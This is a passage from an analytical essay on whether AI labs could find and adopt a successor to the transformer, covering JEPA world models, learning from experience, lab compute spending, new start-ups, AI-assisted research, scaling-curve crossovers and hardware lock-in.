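E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The loss is small when the predicted and actual representations are close. The encoder can leave out the leaves and represent mainly what can be predicted. It could also give every video the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but the representation useless. Using the slow copy to produce the targets, and not adjusting that copy directly, helps to prevent this.

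To control a robot, the predictor also needs to know what the robot does. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned first from ordinary video and then from recordings of a robot arm together with the arm's movements. It can then plan as follows:

1. The encoder represents the current camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. The planner tries out many sequences of movements and predicts where each would lead.
3. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal.
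4. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new image and plans again.

Transformer reports that V-JEPA 2 allowed a robot to move objects it had never seen before. This is real generalisation, but so far the planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. For tasks with several stages, such as picking something up and placing it elsewhere, Meta's researchers gave the robot intermediate pictures to aim for. Long plans are difficult because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. With ten possible movements at each step, there are 100,000 possible 5-step plans and 10^20 possible 20-step plans, though a planner doesn't have to try them all. Small errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the previous one. LeCun and his colleagues hope to solve this with hierarchical planning, in which a system first chooses broad steps and then works out the details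 of each.

The reply is that existing labs can get much of the benefit without giving up their models. Google has based its robotics models on Gemini, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That supports the other half of Douglas's forecast, that robotics would start working faster than people expected. But sorting parts is a short task repeated many times, so it doesn't show that Gemini can plan further ahead than V-JEPA 2. Labs could also use generated worlds as practice environments for the RL they already do.

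JEPA counts as a paradigm shift under the definition used here because it replaces token prediction, even though V-JEPA 2's networks are transformers. But its results are in video and robot arms, and they provide little evidence about whether it would beat language models at programming or mathematics, where those models have been improving fastest. LeCun expects abstract planning to extend to such work eventually. Until someone demonstrates that, JEPA looks more like a competitor in robotics than a replacement for the labs' main models.

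### Learning from experience

In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that a system trained on human data can't get far beyond what people already know. They want AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead. An agent produces new data by acting in the world, and the data improves as the agent does. Silver and Sutton think rewards should come from measurable consequences rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a system that designs materials might learn from tests of their strength. The user would choose the goal, which would determine which measurements count.

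Games provide the best evidence that this can work. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, began with the rules of Go and random weights, and it used no human games. For each move, it searched ahead to find a better move than its network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the search results and predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

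Go is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning (RL) without prior knowledge. The rules give a perfect simulation that takes very little compute, and every game has a winner, even if both players choose moves at random. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner wins about half its games and RL has plenty of successes and failures to compare. By contrast, a language model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 20-token program once in 10^100 attempts on average. Many other programs might also work, but a system with no prior knowledge would almost never earn its first reward. In medicine or business, an attempt can take months and a bad one can do harm, so nobody can run millions of them.

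In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his colleague Javed argue that simulation doesn't fully solve this, because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator and an agent's approximations need continual updating. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake". The need for continual updating makes their programme depend on overcoming forgetting, which they consider "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm resets some of a network's least useful units so that the network can keep learning. However, researchers developed it mainly to preserve this ability, known as plasticity, and a network that has it can still forget what it learned earlier.

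Current labs have a strong reply because they already combine human text with experience. Pretraining produces a model that sometimes succeeds at a task, and RL then trains it further. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system and one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL. More RL could therefore take labs a long way towards what Silver and Sutton want without discarding their existing models. Extending this approach seems harder for work whose results take years to appear or can't be measured by any instrument, but starting without human text wouldn't make rewards for that work easier to find.

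## What the labs are doing alongside their current models

The third premise of the optimistic answer is that the labs are already looking for a successor. Outsiders can judge this from the labs' published research, their leaders' public remarks, and how they spend money and compute. Papers show what a lab's researchers have tried, but a lab has good reason to keep its best results to itself. Public remarks don't commit a lab to anything. Spending would be the best evidence, but Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

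A lab's silence is therefore weak evidence about whether it has a successor project. OpenAI worked on reasoning for years before it released o1. Suppose a lab with a serious successor project would keep quiet about it 90% of the time, and a lab without one would have nothing to announce. Hearing nothing would then lower a 50% estimate that the lab has a project only to 47%. Silence is better evidence that no lab has a finished successor, because a lab that held back a much better system would lose sales.

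### How OpenAI divides its compute

OpenAI's spending is the best documented. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company had shared with investors.

| Use of compute, 2024 | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion |
| All other research and development | $4.5 billion |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion |

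The total for research and development is partly a guess. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, final runs would be 8% of the total instead of 10%, so the assumption makes little difference. Most of the $0.5 billion for final runs probably went on GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, run length and hourly price gives about $390 million for that model alone.

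The other $4.5 billion paid for small-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI spent at most that much looking for a new paradigm, and probably far less, since many of those experiments must have been preparation for new models built the same way as the current ones.

But a new method can start out very cheap. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much compute as their base models. At the top of that range, a reasoning model built on GPT-4o would have cost about $85 million to train, assuming chips ran at 10% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of the research and development total, even though the method changed the whole industry. Spending on a search for the next such method could be just as hard to find in the accounts.

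To check whether OpenAI's pattern was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works, but only MiniMax fits that expectation. Since the data cover three companies and have wide margins of error, the safest conclusion is that developers normally spend most of their research budget on something other than final runs, so OpenAI's doing so isn't a sign that it is exploring unusually widely.

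Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier. The share of its compute used to serve users rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025, but the amount left for research still roughly tripled. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026.

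Epoch says that a lab with a million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. If OpenAI used half of its chips for research and 5% of those for a successor to the transformer, that project would have about 44,000 H100s, enough for one or two such runs at a time. OpenAI can therefore test a new design at the scale of 2023's frontier models without slowing its main work much, though nobody outside the company knows whether it is doing so.

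### Altman's remark

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced. Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and treats the remark as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI.

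The original context doesn't support that reading. Altman seems to have made the remark on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student hackathon at Stanford. The recording also contains his prediction that current second-year students will "graduate into a world with AGI in it", and The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reported that prediction from the event. When asked which area of AI is as undervalued today as OpenAI was in 2016, he suggested looking for a new architecture and added that models were finally smart enough to help find one. So he expects AGI within a few years and also expects someone to find something better than the transformer, but he didn't say that AGI depends on finding it.

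Marcus is right that Altman didn't claim to have found such an architecture. Altman also hasn't given up on scaling. In another talk at Stanford, described in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", though he conceded that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. His remarks are evidence that OpenAI's leadership takes the idea of a successor seriously. They don't show how many people or chips OpenAI has assigned to one, since Altman can advise students to look for a breakthrough without committing any of the company's resources.

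### Tworek's departure

Jerry Tworek's departure is more informative because he gave up a senior job. When he left in January 2026, after nearly seven years, he told his team that he wanted "to try and explore types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Later coverage overstated this as a claim that such research was no longer possible there.

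He explained himself at more length on the podcast Core Memory. According to its summary, he had found it difficult to keep doing high-risk work as OpenAI became more conservative, and he thinks the large AI companies have all gone the same way. The Decoder reports that the obstacles he described included competition for users and siloed teams, which make research across teams difficult. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (2026) cites a Wired report that he struggled to get resources for his next projects and disagreed with Pachocki about the direction of research.

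Pachocki had earlier offered Tworek GPUs for o1 once an early experiment looked promising. The two episodes are consistent if OpenAI gives unproven methods much less compute until they show signs of working. A researcher with a new architecture would then have to produce the first good result with little compute.

In the interview that 许 wrote up, Tworek says nobody has replaced the transformer in almost ten years because alternatives are so hard to try. The code for a new architecture used to be very hard to write. If a design worked at small scale, its inventors then had to win approval for a lot of compute and a team to scale it up. Many ideas were abandoned along the way or no longer looked worthwhile because the transformer had improved so much in the meantime.

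Tworek has a financial interest in this story, since according to Rzeczpospolita his new company was already raising money by the end of January on the promise of doing what the big labs wouldn't. His account is still good evidence that at least one senior researcher with an excellent record couldn't get the support he wanted. It doesn't show that OpenAI had no successor project, because OpenAI may have been backing someone else's.

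### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic's clearest public hint of interest in a different way of learning is Amodei's comment in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Transformer reports that this comment and Douglas's later forecast led people online to wonder whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers didn't. Since Anthropic's models still have frozen weights, the evidence Amodei mentioned may have come from an internal experiment that didn't scale, or just from long contexts and notes working better than expected.

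Anthropic appears to be concentrating on the present recipe. Amodei has defended the scaling of language models in terms similar to Altman's, and Tworek admires the company's focus and credits it with building remarkable coding models despite a smaller team and less compute. Epoch's median estimate is that Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Demand for its models has been rising so fast that it now rents capacity from SpaceX, among others. Each chip it uses for a speculative architecture is one it can't use to serve paying customers or train the next Claude. This makes a large successor project less likely at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google, though a small one could easily exist.

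Google has the widest range of published work on successors. Its researchers have produced a diffusion language model, the Titans memory design and Nested Learning. In early 2025, Google DeepMind also announced plans for "massive generative models that simulate the world", as Transformer reports. Titans and Nested Learning came from Google Research, which is separate from DeepMind, so they may not reflect DeepMind's priorities. If one of these methods turned out to be much better than the transformer, Google would already employ people who understood it.

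Google may look further ahead than it is because it publishes its ideas, while another lab could be testing just as many in secret. Labs are also more likely to publish methods they don't consider decisive, so the published work could leave out the best candidates. And papers don't show how much compute the work received. Epoch puts DeepMind's total compute at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products. The share used to develop successors to the transformer is even less certain.

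Meta developed V-JEPA 2, and Epoch estimates that Meta's main AI lab had the computing power of around a million H100s at the end of 2025. But Yann LeCun, who had pushed for this approach for years and was the person at Meta most committed to replacing language models with it, left in 2025 to start his own company. Meta can still build on the research.

### The new companies

Some of the most determined attempts to replace the current method are now being made at start-ups run by people who left the big labs. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* calls these companies "Neo Labs" and says they believe progress now depends on fundamentally new approaches. Most of the results supporting their ideas come from work their founders did for previous employers.

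| Company | Bet | People | Reported money or compute | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | A new approach it hasn't described | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in 2024 | Nvidia deal for roughly ten times its earlier compute | None known |
| Core Automation | New learning algorithms, and architectures that scale better than transformers | Jerry Tworek, with recruits from Google DeepMind and Anthropic | $100 million raised, up to $500 million more sought | No product by May 2026 |
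| AMI Labs | World models that predict the effects of actions | Yann LeCun | – | V-JEPA 2, built at Meta |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning from experience | David Silver | – | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof, built at DeepMind |

Safe Superintelligence is the hardest to assess. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company's deal with Nvidia increases its compute by an "order of magnitude", but that is hard to interpret without a starting figure. The deal does suggest that Sutskever has something he wants to test at larger scale. Although he has complained that scaling left no room for other ideas, he describes the new period as an age of research "with big computers".

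Core Automation has the most specific plans. It wants to build a model that keeps learning while people use it. Rzeczpospolita mentions claims on social media that the company's systems might need a hundredth of the data that large language models use today. No published result supports this. Even if the claims were true, a model like Olmo Hybrid would need about 60 billion tokens, roughly 600 times what a child has heard or read by early adolescence.

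The company is a start-up with far less money than the frontier labs. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports a first round of $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, with Nvidia among the investors, and talks in May about raising $300–500 million at a valuation of around $4 billion. In August, Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing for a round of up to $500 million. At the rate OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, the first round would last about 18 hours and a second round of $500 million less than four days.

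A hundred million dollars still pays for a lot of experiments. At $2 an hour, it would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year, or fund more than a hundred studies as large as the one Khatri and colleagues used to fit their RL curves, but it would not cover one training run like GPT-4.5's. A company of this size can therefore find a better method and show that it works in small and medium-sized models, but it would need much more money, or a partner, to beat the best existing system. Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* adds that larger labs might put similar ideas into their own products before Core Automation can prove its advantage. The start-up's investors would lose out, but the optimistic answer would still hold because it doesn't depend on who makes the discovery.

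Investors will now pay for several independent searches that may have no revenue for years, which makes it more likely that somebody is working on the right idea. These valuations don't show that investors expect success, though. If a company that found the transformer's successor would be worth $400 billion, an investor who bought in at $4 billion would break even on average with only a 1% chance of finding it, ignoring dilution and the years of waiting.

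Other start-ups have products or results, but their designs depart less from the transformer. Inception Labs sells diffusion language models, and Pathway has shown its latent-reasoning design on puzzles. The Decoder also lists Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, as a Neo Lab. *Transformer* says most start-ups trying to move beyond language models are working on world models or reinforcement learning, so their bets are less independent than the number of companies suggests. If world models don't help with language and reasoning, several companies will fail for the same reason.

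### Research by AI agents

Both Altman and Tworek think AI systems could now help to find a new architecture. Tworek argues that coding agents have made it much easier to write the software for an unusual design, so researchers can return to ideas that earlier teams dropped because they were too much trouble to test. He told an interviewer that cutting an experiment from a month to a day would be a 30-fold speed-up, and he has built Core Automation around this way of working.

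A speed-up that large requires more than faster programming. If a month-long trial takes 20 days of coding and debugging and 10 days of computation, an agent that does the coding and debugging in one day cuts the total to 11 days, making the trial 2.7 times as fast. The rest of the gain would have to come from smaller test runs or more chips. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, makes a similar point in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He says a model may write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because progress is held up wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check its own work.

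Agents are much weaker at choosing what to try. Tworek says they carry out clear instructions very well, but their ideas are usually poor, and the more varied the ideas are, the worse they tend to be. He thinks no current model understands the subject as deeply as someone who has spent ten years on it. At Core Automation, people still choose most of the directions and agents run the experiments. The headline of 许's article gives human researchers two more years, but Tworek said *at least* two years in the interview and called this a rough estimate.

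Poor ideas waste effort even when trials are easy to run, because someone has to work out which apparent successes are real. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas at small scale, and the test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones.

| Good ideas among the 1,000 | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Share of passes that are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
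| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

In the first case, a lab would have to run more than six expensive follow-up tests for each good idea it confirmed, compared with one or two in the second. Tworek seems to recognise this problem. In a conversation summarised by AGI House, a community for AI developers, he says that as agents produce more ideas than people can inspect, the bottleneck moves from generating ideas to verifying them.

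This makes automated research better suited to testing ideas that people have already proposed than to inventing new ones. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the transformer that nobody has tested properly at scale. Alexander's prediction that labs would recover from a stall by trying proposals they already have depends on this kind of testing. Agents could shorten the search a great deal if the transformer's successor is among those proposals, but if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, they would help much less until their judgement improves.

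The labs' data are mixed. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI have grown far more slowly than token use, though one good experiment can be more valuable than many bad ones. METR's partly redacted study suggests a larger effect at Anthropic, but both sets of figures come from companies that are mostly improving transformers. Trial and error by agents suits tuning an established recipe. A new architecture often scores worse until people have spent months tuning it, so an automated search that keeps only immediate improvements would discard it.

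In the discussion Patel hosted, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the AI company Baseten, says much depends on how far the transformer with RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is far, better methods exist, but agents that only refine the current one may never find them. A lab that wants its agents to explore other designs has to tell them to, and has to let them keep working on those designs even while they perform worse than the transformer.

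## Whether a lab could recognise a successor and switch to it

A lab that tests many new designs has to work out which, if any, will beat the transformer at full scale, and then rebuild its main system around that design. The lab needs less compute to recognise a better design if that design starts to outperform the transformer at a small scale.

### How small a trial can be

In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever argued that proving a new idea takes some compute, but far less than the largest amount available. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs. He said the experiments in Google's transformer paper used 8 to 64 GPUs, and that 64 of those were equivalent to about two of today's. He thinks a company does need enormous compute to build the best system, especially when its rivals use the same method.

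*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some support. It catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Google's transformer paper reports using a single machine with eight GPUs, so Sutskever's figure of 64 is generous. Together, the transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in little more than a day.

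Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that tested each idea at larger scale. Patel thinks the later tests were essential. He told Sutskever that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. He asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would tell the next transformer from a brittle idea if it had 50 ideas.

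Sutskever agreed about the history but replied that his company had raised $3 billion and had more compute for research than people assume, because its larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how large a trial has to be. His own account of the 1990s supports Patel. He said that researchers had good ideas then, but their computers could run only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one.

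First experiments are also getting bigger. Barnett found that the compute behind new improvements had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will involve around 1,000 H100s. Researchers probably used some of the extra compute because they had it, not because they needed it.

### When the better method looks worse

Suppose that a lab compares a transformer with a possible successor, and that their reducible losses follow these laws:

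transformer: 0.50·C^(−0.05)

successor: 0.56·C^(−0.07)

Here C is compute, measured in multiples of a small pilot run.

| Compute | Transformer | Successor | Successor's loss relative to the transformer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 0.500 | 0.560 | 12% higher |
| 10× | 0.446 | 0.477 | 7% higher |
| 100× | 0.397 | 0.406 | 2% higher |
| 290× | 0.377 | 0.377 | Equal |
| 1,000× | 0.354 | 0.345 | 2% lower |
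| 10,000× | 0.315 | 0.294 | 7% lower |

These small percentages correspond to large amounts of compute. In the pilot, a transformer could match the successor with about a tenth of the compute. At 10,000 times the pilot's scale, the transformer would need about four times as much compute as the successor. A lab that judged by the pilot alone would reject a method that could later cut its training compute by three quarters.

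The lab could do better by running both designs at several small sizes and comparing slopes, since the successor's disadvantage shrinks as compute grows. But the compute at which the successor overtakes is very sensitive to the difference between the exponents, which is 0.02 here. A difference of 0.03 would put the crossing at 44 times the pilot's compute, and a difference of 0.01 would put it at about 84,000 times. A lab that could measure the difference only to within 0.01 wouldn't know whether the successor would pull ahead soon or only at a scale beyond the lab's largest possible run. The differences researchers have measured for hybrids and diffusion models are much smaller than 0.02.

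If the pilot takes 10^23 operations, a frontier run of 10^27 is 10,000 times as large. With H100s at $2 an hour, running at 40% of peak speed, the pilot costs about $140,000 and a run at the crossing point costs about $40 million. Piloting 50 ideas would cost about $7 million, while testing all 50 at the crossing point would cost about $2 billion. A company with $3 billion could easily test a few at that scale, but it would have to discard most of the 50 on evidence from small runs.

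### Gains that depend on scale

The transformer's history suggests that small trials can show which design is better but understate its advantage. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTM recurrent networks with up to about 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. Extrapolating these trends, they estimate that an LSTM would need about 77 times as much compute at the scale of notable models in 2017, and 352 times as much at 2023's scale, even compared with an early transformer trained according to Kaplan's advice on model size.

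They also tested many of the smaller changes made since 2017, such as different activation functions and ways of representing word order. Together these brought a gain of less than tenfold, which hardly varied with scale. They estimate that two changes, the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefit of the second change would have been almost impossible to see in small runs, because the two methods converge in efficiency within the range that Kaplan's team tested and diverge only beyond it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that a few scale-dependent changes may explain much of the measured progress.

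This evidence doesn't show that a successor's curve will cross the transformer's. The transformer was already ahead of the LSTM in the smallest comparison, so Google's researchers could tell on a single machine that it was better, though not by how much. Sutskever has this kind of case in mind. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but they give no example.

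Their largest figures also depend on extrapolating from tiny models, and they concede that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. They point out that the field took many years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that another architecture could need similar effort. A lab that tests a new design against its standard transformer is therefore comparing an undeveloped design with one that has had years of refinement.

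Noise and bugs can make a better method harder to recognise. In the data experiment by Patel and Han, the model recipe from GPT-NeoX beat GPT-2's at smaller budgets but scored worse on the benchmark at the largest. They suspect noise in the benchmark, because NeoX still did better on held-out loss. Bugs can also make a good idea fail, which is why Sutskever says researchers need a strong prior belief about how AI should work, to sustain them when experiments contradict it. But the same belief can keep a team working on a bad idea for years.

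### What a lab could keep

A lab that had found the right successor would still have to run it on chips and software that engineers have tuned for transformers. Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication that networks depend on. Networks with many layers became practical only after researchers started using graphics chips (GPUs) designed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

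Hooker's more recent example of an idea that lost out is the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its performance collapsed on GPUs and Google's specialised chips because they were so heavily optimised for matrix multiplication. She put the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million and the time at two to three years. The leading labs could now easily pay many times that amount, so the delay matters more than the money. For hardware made from new materials, she cites lead times of 10 to 20 years.

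How much hardware lock-in would delay a switch depends on the successor. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that specialised hardware may lead the field to concentrate on transformers and neglect text diffusion, but diffusion models are a weak example of lock-in because they usually consist of transformer layers and suit GPUs well. Hybrids also run on existing chips, though they need new software. Lock-in is a much more serious obstacle for spiking neurons or analog computing, where a lab might have to wait years for suitable chips before it could run a convincing trial.

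The software would take work in either case. A quarter of the improvements in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no training compute, and many of these were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation. Engineers had to test them on large numbers of chips before relying on them. A lab that dropped attention would have to replace the parts of this software written for it, including the programs that store keys and values while serving customers. This is well-defined programming, so coding agents should be able to shorten the work.

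Most of a lab's other assets would still be useful. It could keep its data centres, staff and customers, and reuse its RL tasks and scoring programs if the new model also read and wrote text. Its training data would probably carry over too, since Patel and Han found that the gains from better data hardly depended on the model recipe. But all their recipes used transformers, so this is weaker evidence about a system that learns differently.

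A lab's largest loss in switching would be its trained weights, unless it could convert its old model. But labs already discard weights whenever they pretrain a new base model, which OpenAI has done several times in 2026. If a lab switched when it was about to train a new base model anyway, the switch would mainly add the work of writing new software and repeating the tuning, and the risk that the new model disappoints.

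### Why scaling is easier to fund

Sutskever told Patel that companies love scaling pretraining because it gives them "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". More compute and data reliably produce a better model, whereas a company that funds research instead can't be sure its researchers will come up with anything.

This explains why a lab would hesitate to stake its next frontier run on an untested design, but a trial risks far less. In the example above, following one candidate to the crossing point takes about 3% of the compute of a frontier run. Adding that compute to the lab's next transformer would cut the reducible loss by about 0.14%, while a successful successor would cut it by 7%. Leaving aside the resources needed to switch, the trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than about one in fifty. A lab that cared only about its expected results would therefore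 test quite a few unlikely candidates while scaling still worked.

Labs may test fewer than that because the people deciding face different incentives. A team whose long shot fails may have little to show for a year's work, and a manager who delays a product to pursue one can lose customers to a rival. Tworek's experience at OpenAI suggests that these pressures exist. They also affect which ideas labs test, because a team short of compute will prefer a method that looks good immediately to one that might overtake the transformer at 290 times the scale.

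### What earlier technologies suggest

Richard Foster argued in 1986 that technologies improve along successive S-curves, and that leading companies fail when they stay on the old curve after a new technology has passed it. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School gave a different explanation in 1997, based largely on the history of disk drives. Newcomers kept bringing out smaller drives that held less data than the leading makers' customers wanted. They sold these to buyers who cared more about size, increased the capacity, and eventually took over the main market. The leaders had ignored the small drives because their best customers didn't want them and the early profits were low.

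*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) tested Christensen's theory of disruption on 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting and monitors. Newcomers with an initially inferior technology were responsible for only 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the old one in performance, and 25% of the cases in which a company using the new technology overtook the market leader. These shares don't show a newcomer's odds of success, because they depend on how many newcomers tried. But the paper also estimated the rate of disruption directly, and found that established companies caused it at a significantly higher rate than newcomers. Research on whether dominant firms lead or lag in innovation has given conflicting answers, according to *What Will the Future Bring* (Chandy, Prabhu and Antia).

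Christensen's theory partly fits AI. A successor that loses to the transformer in a pilot resembles a small disk drive, and companies already sell diffusion models mainly on speed. But his explanation of why leaders fail doesn't fit well. A lab's customers buy answers, so the lab could change the architecture without having to sell them a different product, and a successor that could do the old model's work would immediately have a large market. Gerard Tellis says in the American Marketing Association's *How Market Incumbents Can Navigate Disruptive Technology Change* (2021) that established companies often wait until a new market is profitable before committing resources. A lab whose successor already had a market would have little reason to wait. World models for robots fit Christensen's pattern better, because their first customers may be quite different from the people who pay for chatbots.

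Sood and Tellis also describe a theory from Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson that seems more useful here. Tushman and Anderson argue that leaders fail when a new technology makes their expertise worthless and survive when it builds on that expertise. A hybrid would build on nearly everything a frontier lab knows. A system that learned from its own experience without human text would make much of the lab's data and pretraining skill irrelevant, so newcomers would have a better chance.

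Most technologies in Sood and Tellis's data went long periods without improvement and then made sudden large gains, rather than following Foster's S-curves. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for many years and lost its lead to arc-discharge lighting, then regained it after a large improvement almost 20 years later. OpenAI's pretraining losses look similar so far, with a long level stretch and then a steep fall in 2026. A lab that mistook the level stretch for a ceiling and abandoned the transformer in 2025 would have left just before a large improvement. Because a plateau is a poor signal for when to switch, labs have good reason to develop a successor alongside the transformer.

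Economists use the term "sailing-ship effect" for the claim that an old technology improves faster once a new one threatens it, as sailing ships supposedly did after steamships appeared. Gas-discharge lighting may also be an example, though the lamp's recovery came so late that the threat may not have caused it. AI labs already work so hard on transformers that a threat might not add much effort, but rival architectures do supply ideas. Hybrids, for instance, borrow their fixed-size memory from recurrent designs. If transformers keep absorbing the best features of their competitors, a full switch will come later, but the improvements will keep progress going in the meantime.

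### A leader jumps, or a newcomer does

In one outcome, a current leader develops the successor and switches to it. The lab could use its own chips and data to do this while still selling and improving its transformers, and outsiders might notice only that its next model was unusually good. If the lab started early enough, there would be no pause in progress.

A newcomer might find the method instead. If it couldn't afford to scale the method up, progress at the frontier would depend on how quickly a larger company adopted the idea. Sutskever told Patel that a rival's success would show everyone else that "something different is possible, and that is information", though it wouldn't make the method clear to them. Other labs matched o1 within about five months, but they already had the base models they needed. The company that introduces a technology often isn't the one that profits from it.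 In Sood and Tellis's history of monitors, Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung became the market leader.

A leader could also try to buy the newcomer to get both the method and the people who understand it, but the founders may not want to sell. Sutskever says Meta offered to buy Safe Superintelligence while the company was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, and he refused. His co-founder Daniel Gross then joined Meta, so a leader that can't buy a company may still be able to hire someone who knows its plans.

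A successor that learned continually would be harder for rivals to copy. Patel argued that the first company with such a system could put copies of it into many jobs and combine what they learned. A rival that later worked out the algorithm would still lack that experience. Sutskever called the argument valid but expects companies to specialise, each becoming so good at certain kinds of work that others decide not to try to catch up. If Patel is right, overall progress could continue while most of today's labs fell behind, even after they understood the new method.

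## Which is likely to come first

Nobody can yet predict when returns to scaling will flatten, because forecasters can't detect a ceiling from early data. They can say more about when labs might run short of text, chips, power or money. Any of these shortages could slow progress by limiting inputs, even while the scaling law still holds.

### When the current curve might level off

| Possible cause | Plausible timing | Inputs or returns |
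| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little human-written text | Before 2030 | Inputs, though it can also bend the loss curve |
| Largest runs outgrow the supply of chips | 2028 or 2029 | Inputs |
| Too little electricity | By 2030 | Inputs |
| Investors spend less | 2027 at the earliest, more likely 2028–2030 | Inputs |
| RL becomes too expensive to scale | From 2027 | Mostly inputs |
| Labs or governments limit scaling | Unpredictable | Inputs |
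| The scaling law breaks | No dated forecast | Returns |

Training compute can probably keep growing for a few more years. Epoch AI's August 2024 study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, examined the limits set by power, chips, data and the delays inside very large training runs. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would likely be feasible by 2030. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reported that the compute used in the largest runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It found no single compelling reason for that growth to stop before 2030.

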